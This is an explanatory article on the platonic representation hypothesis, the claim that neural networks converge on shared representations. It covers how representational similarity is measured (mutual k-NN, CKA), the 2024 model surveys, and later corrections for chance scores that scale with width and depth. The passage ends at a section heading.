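# The platonic representation hypothesis: do neural networks converge on a shared model of reality?

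## What the hypothesis claims and how similarity between models is measured

The platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that, as neural networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their architecture, training objective or kind of training data. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed it in a position paper. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

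A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, or vector. That vector is the network's representation, or embedding, of the input. A photograph of a dog becomes perhaps a thousand numbers in a vision model, and a sentence about a dog becomes a few thousand in a language model. Images, text and sound are different modalities, or kinds of data. Training sets the numbers, and engineers don't choose what each one stands for. The hypothesis concerns these representations rather than the models' outputs. Two classifiers could both label every dog correctly and still arrange dogs, wolves and cars quite differently in their representations.

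### One world behind the data

Huh and colleagues label the world Z. A camera turns Z into images, X, and a person describing the same scene turns it into text, Y. A vision model learns only from X and a language model only from Y, but both X and Y come from Z. They therefore argue that a network that models either kind of data well enough should learn the structure of Z. They define a "statistical model of reality" as a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, meaning how probable each combination of events is.

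The name refers to the allegory of the cave in Plato's *Republic*, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on the wall. In the machine-learning version, the training data are the shadows and the models are the prisoners, but the models recover more and more of the world outside. The analogy is loose because Plato placed ideal forms outside the cave, beyond the reach of the senses, whereas the hypothesis puts the ordinary world there, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains. Convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, is a closer philosophical relative, and Huh and colleagues cite it as such.

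An image (X) and a text (Y) do not carry quite the same information about the reality they represent (Z). A photograph of an apple shows whether the fruit is red or green, but the word "apple" does not. Huh and colleagues give this example on the paper's project page and add that the text has to be descriptive enough for their argument to work.

### The Anna Karenina scenario

Part of the idea appeared earlier in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), which described two extremes to which training might lead. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network learns its own internal representation, incompatible with those of other networks, even if they differ only in their random starting values. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. The name comes from the opening claim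 of Tolstoy's novel that all happy families are alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

Two predictions follow from the Anna Karenina scenario. If networks A and B are both good, plugging the internals of A into B should cause little loss in performance ("all roads lead to Rome"). If A is better than B, plugging them in should improve B ("more is better").

The platonic hypothesis includes this scenario and adds that the representation shared by successful models reflects the statistics of the world behind the data. It also extends to similarity between image models and language models, which Bansal and colleagues' scenario does not require, as their work was on vision models.

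### Four claims of rising strength

The one-sentence hypothesis packs together four claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

1. Models are similar. Networks with different architectures, objectives or training sets represent the same inputs in similar ways.
2. Similarity rises with capability. Larger or better models agree with each other more than smaller or worse ones do. This rise is what "convergence" means.
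3. The similarity crosses modalities. A vision model and a language model agree about matching images and texts, and agree more as they improve.
4. The endpoint is a model of reality. What the models approach is a representation of the events that produce all the observations.

Each of these claims could be true even if the next one is false. For instance, all image classifiers might share edge detectors but never become any more alike than that. Strong models trained on the same dataset might agree because they all learned its quirks. Agreement between models with different training sets is better evidence of something in the world, and agreement across modalities is better still, as Quanta Magazine notes. Claim 4 needs a further argument because similarity scores only compare models with each other.

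Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong. They probably disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. By 2024, about a decade of experiments supported claim 1. For claim 4, Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a mathematical argument about an idealised world and a small study of colour.

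### Kernels and representational alignment

Researchers compare two networks by comparing the similarities within each one. They measure how close "dog" lies to "wolf" in each model and check whether such closeness follows the same pattern in both. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Comparing the networks' vectors number by number wouldn't work, because the four-hundredth number in one has no particular counterpart in the other, and the vectors may differ in length.

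Huh and colleagues set this out in three definitions. A representation is a function $f$ that assigns a vector $f(x)$ to each input $x$. Its kernel is the inner product of the vectors for each pair of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so for vectors of equal length it is largest when they point the same way. With $n$ inputs, the kernel is a table of $n$ rows and $n$ columns. An alignment metric $m(K_1, K_2)$ takes two such tables and returns one number, the degree of representational alignment between the models. (This use of "alignment" has nothing to do with making AI systems follow human values.)

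Images and captions fit the same scheme as long as they come in pairs. If image $x_i$ belongs to caption $y_i$, the two kernels are

$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j) \rangle, \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j) \rangle$$

Row 7 of either table then concerns the same item, although one model processed only its picture and the other only its caption.

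A kernel ignores rotations. Suppose a second model produces the vectors of the first, all turned by the same rotation matrix $R$. A rotation matrix satisfies $R^\top R = I$, the identity matrix, and therefore

$$\langle Rf(x_i), Rf(x_j) \rangle = f(x_i)^\top R^\top R\, f(x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every coordinate but leaves the inner product at 0.6. Reflecting the vectors or reordering the neurons also preserves the inner product.

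This matters because retraining a network can rotate its representations. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network on handwritten digits several times from scratch. The network represented each digit as two numbers, so they could plot the results directly. The plots had different orientations, but the distances between digits stayed about the same.

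In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against using a score that is unchanged by rotations and by any stretching or shearing that a further linear layer could undo. They proved that such a score gives the same value for all representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, provided the vectors are linearly independent. Wide layers often have that many neurons.

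### The mutual k-NN score

The main measure in the 2024 paper looks only at near neighbours. For each item in a gallery, meaning the set of $n$ items under comparison, one lists the $k$ items whose vectors lie closest to it in the first model, and does the same for the second model. The share of the list that the two models have in common, averaged over all items, is the mutual k-NN score (k-NN stands for k nearest neighbours):

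$$m_{\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_1(i) \cap S_2(i)|}{k}$$

Here $S_1(i)$ and $S_2(i)$ are the two neighbour lists of item $i$. The score runs from 0, for no neighbours in common, to 1, for identical lists.

In an example with five captioned pictures and $k = 2$, a vision model gives the two nearest neighbours of each picture, and a language model gives the two nearest neighbours of each caption.

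| Item | Vision neighbours | Text neighbours | In common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | dog | 0.5 |
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, bus | dog | 0.5 |
| car | bus, dog | bus, cat | bus | 0.5 |
| bus | car, dog | car, cat | car | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 3, and dividing by five items gives a score of 0.6. The order within a list does not count, so "dog" scores 1 even though the models disagree about whether the wolf or the cat comes first. "Mutual" refers to the neighbours that both models list for the same item. Two items do not have to be each other's neighbours. For example, the dog is on the car's vision list, but the car is not on the dog's. Random lists would score 0.5 on average in a gallery this small, so 0.6 is only slightly above chance.

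Huh and colleagues divide by $k$ in their formula, but a table in their paper describes the score as intersection over union. That would mean dividing by the number of distinct items across the two lists, which would give about 0.47 here.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole of both tables. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way of comparing neural networks. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the first model's vectors, and $Y$ the same for the second model, after subtracting from each column its mean. Linear CKA is

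$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the first centred kernel's entry times the second's. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two kernel tables, with each table read as one very long vector. It reaches 1 when the tables match up to an overall scale. If each representation consisted of a single number, it would be the familiar squared correlation coefficient.

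CKA is a global measure, because every pair of inputs enters the sum, while mutual k-NN is a local one, so they can give different results. For example, two models might place the same dog breeds next to each other but differ in how far they place dogs from buses and violins. Mutual k-NN would then be high, and CKA could be low.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict, as it also counts pairs such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose similarity may not be worth measuring. This reasoning is sensible, but they chose the measure after finding that another showed little. They also built a hybrid that applies the CKA formula only to pairs that are near neighbours in both models. The trend between vision and language models became clearer as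 they shrank the neighbourhood from the full gallery. This would make sense if models are similar in which items they place close together but much less similar in their overall layout.

### Earlier evidence that models share representations

The experiments behind claim 1 began with Lenc and Vedaldi (2014). In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, they joined the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another, and trained a simple linear layer between them to convert one set of vectors into the other. This technique is called model stitching. The upper layers came from AlexNet, which mislabelled 43% of the test images when intact. With lower layers from a network trained to recognise places, the hybrid also mislabelled 43% when the join came after the first of five convolutional layers, and 65% when it came after the fifth.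 Without the converting layer, the error was above 99%. The early layers were therefore interchangeable, but the later ones only partly so. Kornblith and colleagues found much the same with CKA, where early layers but not later ones were similar across datasets. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, an early sign of claim 2.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test their two predictions. When they stitched together networks that differed only in their random start, error rose by at most 3%. It rose by at most 5% when one network had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. Weaker networks improved when given lower layers that had more data, more width or longer training. For the pairs in which only one network had used labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. One reason the two measures disagree is that a stitching layer can discard whatever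 the upper layers do not need. Appending a thousand random numbers to every vector therefore lowers CKA but does not affect stitching. The stitching layer can also undo stretching that changes the kernel, so successful stitching shows weaker agreement than matching kernels do.

Moschella and colleagues removed the need for a trained layer. They described each item by its cosine similarity to a set of reference items, called anchors, which amounts to using a few columns of a normalised kernel as coordinates. Rotating the vectors doesn't change these similarities, and parts of different networks can be joined without further training ("zero-shot" stitching). In one test, they trained a classifier to separate good from bad ratings in English product reviews, then applied it to reviews in other languages, encoded by separate language-specific models. On the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect, it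 scored 82.8 for Spanish, 78.5 for French and 65.7 for Japanese, against 90.1 for English. With the raw vectors, the three foreign scores were 43.7, 54.4 and 48.7, no better than guessing. The method requires some matched items to be known in advance as anchors, which in this test were English reviews and their machine translations.

The finest-grained work compares single neurons. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) ran the same images through pairs of vision models, including image classifiers and generators, and correlated the activity of each unit in one model with each unit in the other. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five best matches. Across eight models, they typically found about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, contours and colours. Because the search discards units that don't match, it shows that common units exist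 but not how much of each network they make up. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports such matches in language models too, for example between Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B, from three separate model families.

Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, helped find the Rosetta neurons and has advised three of the four proponents of the platonic hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong.

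## The 2024 surveys of trained vision and language models

Earlier studies had mostly compared a few networks at a time. Huh and colleagues compared dozens of existing trained models to check whether the better ones were also more alike, first among vision models and then between vision and language models. They also checked whether language models that are more similar to a vision model do better on reasoning tests. These surveys are the 2024 paper's main new evidence for claims 2 and 3, that similarity rises with capability and that it extends across modalities.

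### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues rated 78 vision models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 image classification tasks that range from ordinary photographs to medical scans and counting objects. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. This procedure, known as linear probing, tests how much useful information a simple classifier can extract. A model "solved" a task if it reached 80% of the best score among the 78. If the best model labelled 90% of the images correctly, the others needed 72%. They then grouped the models into bins by how many tasks each had solved.

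"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured similarity by running 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, through every model and computing mutual k-NN scores with k = 10. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because two random sets of ten neighbors drawn from the other 999 images would overlap by about 1% on average. Places-365 shares no images with the VTAB tasks, although both contain natural photographs.

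Models in the stronger bins resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues plotted the bin averages but did not list the values. They also mapped the models, using the negative logarithm of two models' score as the distance between them. A score of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.7, and a score of 0.05 gives 3.0. The competent models cluster tightly on this map, while the weak ones are scattered.

The mix of models affects how much one can read into this.

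| Architecture | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tiny to giant | 17 | Classification on ImageNet-21K, masked autoencoding, DINO or CLIP; some also fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-1K, Places-365 or one of 9 synthetic image sets |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | None (random weights) |
| ResNet-18 | 49 | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-100, Places-365 or one of 47 realistic and synthetic image sets |

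Sixty of the 78 models are ResNets, an older and usually smaller design than vision transformers, trained by contrastive learning. In this method, a network learns to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two altered copies of one picture, and dissimilar vectors to unrelated inputs. Many of these ResNets were trained on artificial images. The weak bins therefore probably hold many small networks, each trained on a different, unusual dataset, while the strong bins hold large transformers trained on big collections of photographs. If so, the weak models may differ because their datasets do, and overlapping training data may partly explain why the strong models agree.

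The 49 ResNet-18 models come closest to a controlled comparison because they share an architecture and training objective but differ in their training data. Huh and colleagues pooled them with the other models, so the bins do not separate the effect of data from the effects of size and architecture.

### Matching pictures with captions

The comparison between modalities used 1,024 pictures and their captions from the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset (WIT). The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, in several sizes. The vision models were all vision transformers, trained in five ways: classification on ImageNet-21K, masked autoencoding (MAE), DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K.

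The procedure for one vision model and one language model goes as follows.

1. Give each picture to the vision model. At every layer, keep the class token, an extra vector in which a vision transformer gathers information about the whole image.
2. Give each caption to the language model, which produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). At every layer, average these vectors into one.
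3. Cap entries above the 95th percentile, because transformers produce a few enormous values that could dominate the distances. Scale each vector to length 1.
4. Pick one layer from each model. List every item's ten nearest neighbours among the other 1,023 in both layers, and compute the mutual k-NN score.
5. Repeat this for all pairs of layers and keep the highest score.

With $\ell$ and $\ell'$ standing for layers of the vision and language model, the reported alignment is thus

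$$\max_{\ell,\, \ell'} \; m_{\text{NN}}\!\left(f_{\text{img}}^{(\ell)},\, f_{\text{text}}^{(\ell')}\right)$$

Huh and colleagues took the maximum over pairs of layers because it isn't obvious in advance at which depth a vision model and a language model should agree. They borrowed the idea from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings. For a vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32, this means searching 768 pairs. They also compared features joined from several layers.

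They chose to average over tokens after trying alternatives. When they kept only the vector of the caption's last token, they found no strong alignment. They then placed the caption in a prompt that broke off just before naming what the image shows, and again kept only the last token's vector. This gave trends similar to those from averaging, with slightly lower scores. The prompt may have helped because these language models use the last vector to predict the next word, and predicting what follows a bare caption requires little summary of the scene.

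To rank the language models by capability, Huh and colleagues measured how well they predict text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. Adding up these costs over a text of $B$ bytes and dividing by its length gives

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{t} \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

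where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. If a model gives a four-byte token a probability of 1/8, the token costs 3 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte. A better model might give it a probability of 1/4, which costs 2 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a comparison between models that cut text into pieces of different lengths. The capability axis shows 1 minus bits per byte, so that higher is better, measured on 4 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

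Alignment rose roughly linearly with this score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. Huh and colleagues note on their project page that bigger vision models also aligned better with language models. The highest alignment was about 0.16, so the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours.

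CLIP scored higher than the other vision models, probably because OpenAI trained it to match images with their captions. Language therefore directly shaped how CLIP represents images, so its agreement with language models is poor evidence that vision and language models converge on their own. MAE and DINOv2 are a better test because they learn from images without captions or labels.

Huh and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP to classify ImageNet pictures lowered its alignment with language models, but they did not test why. One plausible explanation is that classification trains a network only to tell object categories apart, so the network may lose other details that a caption might mention, such as the setting, the people or what they are doing.

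### Alignment and scores on reasoning tests

If models are approaching an accurate picture of reality, better-aligned models should be more useful. Huh and colleagues tested this by plotting each language model's alignment with DINOv2 against its score on two text-only tests. In Hellaswag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday situation. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems. For this comparison they added newer language models from the OLMo, LLaMA 3, Gemma and Mistral families.

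Better-aligned models scored higher on both Hellaswag and GSM8K. The relationship was linear on Hellaswag. On GSM8K, scores improved little over much of the alignment range and then rose steeply among the most aligned models, a pattern that resembles what researchers call emergence. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the Hellaswag trend partly continues for newer models, but the GSM8K trend does not.

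Larger language models trained on more text tend to do better on almost every test, and they also align better with DINOv2. Their size and training data could therefore explain the correlation between alignment and GSM8K scores, even if alignment itself doesn't help a model solve word problems. This explanation is especially likely for GSM8K because its arithmetic has little to do with how things look. A better test would compare language models that predict text equally well and check whether the better-aligned ones still score higher.

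### Results with other similarity measures

An appendix to the paper compares eight measures. Some count only shared neighbours, others take the order of the neighbours into account, and three use every pair of items.

| Measure | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | Global |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a correction for sample bias | Global |
| SVCCA | Correlations between the main directions of variation | Global |
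| Mutual k-NN | Shared neighbours, in any order | Local |
| CKNNA | Pairwise similarities, restricted to shared neighbours | Local |
| Cycle k-NN | Whether an item's neighbour in one model counts the item as a neighbour in the other | Local |
| Edit-distance k-NN | The number of edits that turn one neighbour list into the other | Local |
| Longest-common-subsequence k-NN | The longest sequence of neighbours in the same order in both lists | Local |

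CKNNA, Huh and colleagues' hybrid of CKA and nearest neighbours, becomes ordinary CKA when the neighbourhood includes the whole gallery. The edit-distance and longest-common-subsequence measures also become global at that size, because they compare complete rankings.

Across the 78 vision models, most measures of similarity had strong rank correlations with each other, meaning that they largely agreed about which pairs of models were more alike. Every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but the p-values add little. They only rule out a correlation of zero, and the 3,003 pairs of models are not independent, since each model appears in 77 of them.

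This agreement between measures seems at odds with Huh and colleagues' first results using CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even within a single modality. Both results can be true if CKA ranks pairs in much the same order as the neighbour measures but gives them scores that are closer together, which would make a trend harder to see.

Between vision and language models, the choice of measure mattered more, and the strength of the trend also depended on how the vision models had been trained. The appendix plots the test in which shrinking the neighbourhood made the trend clearer. For that plot, Huh and colleagues subtracted a baseline model's score and divided by the standard deviation. The plot therefore shows how consistent the trend is at each neighbourhood size, but not how large the increase is, because a small increase that all the models follow could look as steep as a large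 one.

### What a survey of existing models can show

In the caption experiment, models that learned from images alone agreed with language models well above chance, which is direct evidence for the agreement part of claim 3. It is much weaker evidence about why agreement rises with capability, because nobody varied one property of the models while holding the others fixed. Larger models are usually deeper, wider and newer, and they have often learned from more data, so any of these differences could drive the trend.

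BLOOM was trained on many languages, which probably lowers its score on a largely English collection such as OpenWebText at any given size. A difference between BLOOM and LLaMA may therefore reflect the mix of languages rather than general capability. The language models also come from only three families, and models within a family share most of their training data and design, so the many points on a plot are not independent.

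Part of the rise could also come from the scoring procedure. The score is the highest across all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs, tend to score higher by chance. Greater width also inflates some measures. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, linear CKA's correlation with capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while mutual k-NN's stayed near 0.85.

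Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of models is a further limit. Researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like people, and the available hardware favours some designs over others. Every model in the caption experiment was a transformer. Similar designs might produce similar representations even if a very different network could do the same tasks in another way.

Vision and language models may also agree because their training data reflects the same human habits. People photograph and write about many of the same things, and they tend to put related things together in both photographs and text. Models could learn these habits without approaching a full model of the world. A correlation between capability and alignment is not enough to distinguish this explanation from convergence on such a model.

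### How to read a score of 0.16

The best pairs of vision and language models reached an alignment score of only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score indicates strong alignment, with noise accounting for the remainder, or poor alignment, with major differences still to explain.

Both readings have some support. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level, but it also means that more than eight of every ten neighbours differ on average. The average doesn't show how the agreement is distributed across items. About 164 of the 1,024 items could have identical neighbour lists while the rest share nothing, or nearly every item could share one or two neighbours.

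A small gallery makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose it contains three lighthouses, and for each one, both models list the other two but fill the remaining eight places with different coastal scenes and towers. The score for these items would be 0.2, although the two models' lists share the only close matches available. But grouping lighthouses together requires only coarse distinctions, and models that both do so could still differ on which two lighthouses are most alike.

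The captions also limit the score because they leave out much of what a picture shows. In a separate test, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased alignment, so missing information explains at least some of the gap. Judging how much of the gap is left to explain would require knowing how two good models of the same modality score on the same items. If two vision models had only two or three neighbours in common, 0.16 would be close to the highest score achievable in practice. If they had eight in common, most of the gap would reflect real differences in how models represent pictures and text.

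## Correcting similarity scores for chance, width and depth

Two models with nothing in common could score 0.8 on CKA but about 0.01 on mutual k-NN. Gröger and colleagues traced the source of these chance scores and found that, for CKA and several related measures, they grow with model size. This is a serious problem for the claim that similarity rises with capability, because larger models would appear to converge even if they became no more alike. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the 2024 caption experiment with the chance part of each score removed.

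### Why wide models look alike

The width $d$ of a representation is the number of entries in each vector. Suppose two models give each of $n$ items a vector of random noise, and the two sets of noise are unrelated. If the vectors are wide, the CKA score can still be well above zero. CKA's numerator adds up the squared covariances between every entry of the first model's vectors and every entry of the second's. In random noise, each covariance is close to zero but not exactly zero, and squaring them stops positive and negative values from cancelling out. The sum has $d_x \times d_y$ terms, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths of the two models, so it grows as the models get wider.

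If all entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each squared covariance averages $1/(n-1)$. The expected total, which Gröger and colleagues call the null interaction energy, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n-1} X^\top Y$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' centred matrices.

A rough calculation turns this into a CKA score. Let both models have width $d$, and let $n$ be large enough to ignore the difference between $n$ and $n-1$. The numerator $\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2$ is then about $nd^2$. In the denominator, $X^\top X$ has $d$ diagonal entries of about $n$ each, and roughly $d^2$ other entries whose squares average $n$. Its squared norm is therefore about $dn^2 + d^2n$, or $nd(n+d)$, and the same holds for $Y^\top Y$. This gives

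$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, pure noise scores 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. The widths in the caption experiment ran from about 192 to 8,192, where noise would score 0.16 and 0.89. Lowering the noise score at a width of 4,096 to 0.1 would take almost 37,000 items. Real representations usually vary along far fewer directions than random noise, so their chance scores are lower than this formula gives but still rise with width.

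This happens because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length. The kernel table, which lists their inner products, then has large, almost equal values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else. Any two such tables look alike, even though all they have in common is that every item resembles itself.

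Width also inflates CKA for models that do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which both models' vectors mix a common signal with separate noise. As width grows and the number of items stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 however weak the common signal is. They also measured chance scores for real vision transformers of different widths on the same 1,024 images. Chance scores rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

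Mutual k-NN has a different chance level. If both neighbour lists are random, each of the $k$ items on the first list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being on the second, so the expected score is $k/(n-1)$. This is 0.5 in the five-picture example and 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. The chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$, not on width, and researchers can keep $k$ and $n$ the same for every pair of models.

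### Why deep models look alike

The 2024 experiment's search for the best-matching pair of layers also favours deeper models, which offer more pairs. If the models have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the search covers $M = L_A L_B$ pairs, and for unrelated models the expected best score obeys

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant (3 is large enough). The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. A search over 4 pairs gives a factor of 1.2, and a search over 16,384 pairs gives 3.1. The formula is also only an upper limit, since neighbouring layers of a network resemble each other and do not count as fully separate tries. Still, when Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models made of random noise, the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers per model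 from 2 to 128.

Width raises the chance score of every pair of layers, and depth adds more pairs to search. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the two effects add up.

Searching for the best layer pair barely inflates mutual k-NN scores at this gallery size. Assuming the items are independent, chance scores vary by only about 0.001 around their mean of 0.0098. The best of 768 layer pairs would then score about 0.013 by chance, far below the 0.16 that the best vision and language models reach.

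### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data to estimate the score each pair of models would get by chance, a procedure they call null calibration. For a vision model and a language model, it works as follows.

1. Score every pair of layers on the correctly matched pictures and captions. Keep the highest score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
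3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $c$. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.55 and a chance threshold of 0.40, while a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.85 and a chance threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.25. The raw scores would make it look as if models converge strongly as they grow, but the whole increase comes from the higher chance threshold.

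Each shuffle has to apply the same new order to every layer of the language model. The layers resemble each other because they process the same captions. A common shuffle preserves this resemblance while breaking the link between captions and pictures. If every layer had its own shuffle, the layers would behave like unrelated tries, so the best shuffled score would tend to be too high and the calibration would remove some real similarity. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum leaves the final score too high, because the search over layers still inflates it. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this in their simulation.

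Shuffling uses the models' actual vectors, so it requires no assumptions about what the representations look like, and it works for any similarity measure. For CKA, it gives nearly the same correction as an existing analytic formula for removing the bias. It does assume that the items are interchangeable, so a gallery with several frames from the same video, for example, would require shuffling whole groups.

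### What remains of the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the pictures and captions from the 2024 experiment. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
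|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a distance-based (RBF) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Procrustes analysis rotates one model's vectors onto the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so its figures come from only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 vision models. On those pairs, linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

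Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears. The correlation of −0.01 for unbiased CKA supports this, but the 0.45 for linear CKA is still a moderate trend. The two versions of CKA measure nearly the same thing, and calibration should remove the bias from both, so the gap means that the size of the remaining trend depends on details of the calculation. The near-identical correlations for mutual k-NN are much easier to interpret, because there was hardly any chance score to remove.

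All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both the global and local measures, so vision and language models share some global structure. However, the calibrated global scores do not clearly increase as language models improve.

The result also held for video. Gröger and colleagues compared the same language models with four sizes of the video model VideoMAE on 1,024 clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size. Mutual k-NN rose with language-model capability for the two larger video models, but the two smaller ones scored low with every language model.

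### Agreement about neighbours without agreement about distances

CKA can also be made local by changing its kernel. The RBF kernel replaces the inner product with

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With a small bandwidth, only very close items count, and how much they count depends on their exact distance. If models agreed about their immediate surroundings in every respect, this measure should show it.

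At a bandwidth of 0.1, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. At 0.5, similarity first rose with language-model capability, then levelled off and dipped slightly for the largest models. At 2 and 5, similarity was above chance but did not clearly rise with capability. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

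The result at 0.1 is weak evidence for this, because the kernel leaves little to compare. If vectors have length 1, as in the caption experiment, two items with a cosine similarity of 0.9 get a kernel value of only 0.00005. Unless a model places its items very close together, almost all entries off the table's diagonal are near zero, which explains the raw scores near 1. Two models could have fairly similar distances between items and still fail this test.

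Gröger and colleagues nevertheless propose a narrower version of the platonic hypothesis, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. On their project page, they describe this as increasing agreement on "who is near whom". They named the hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations between things in his *Categories*.

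This hypothesis is weaker because matching distances guarantee matching neighbours, but not the other way round. Suppose one model places four items on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 100 and 103. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, although the middle gap is 9 in one and 99 in the other. Huh and colleagues' claim about the endpoint requires models to approach one particular kernel. Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not show this, because many different kernels can have identical neighbour lists. The evidence also covers only fairly coarse neighbourhoods, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the gallery.

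### Local versus global, or neighbours versus distances

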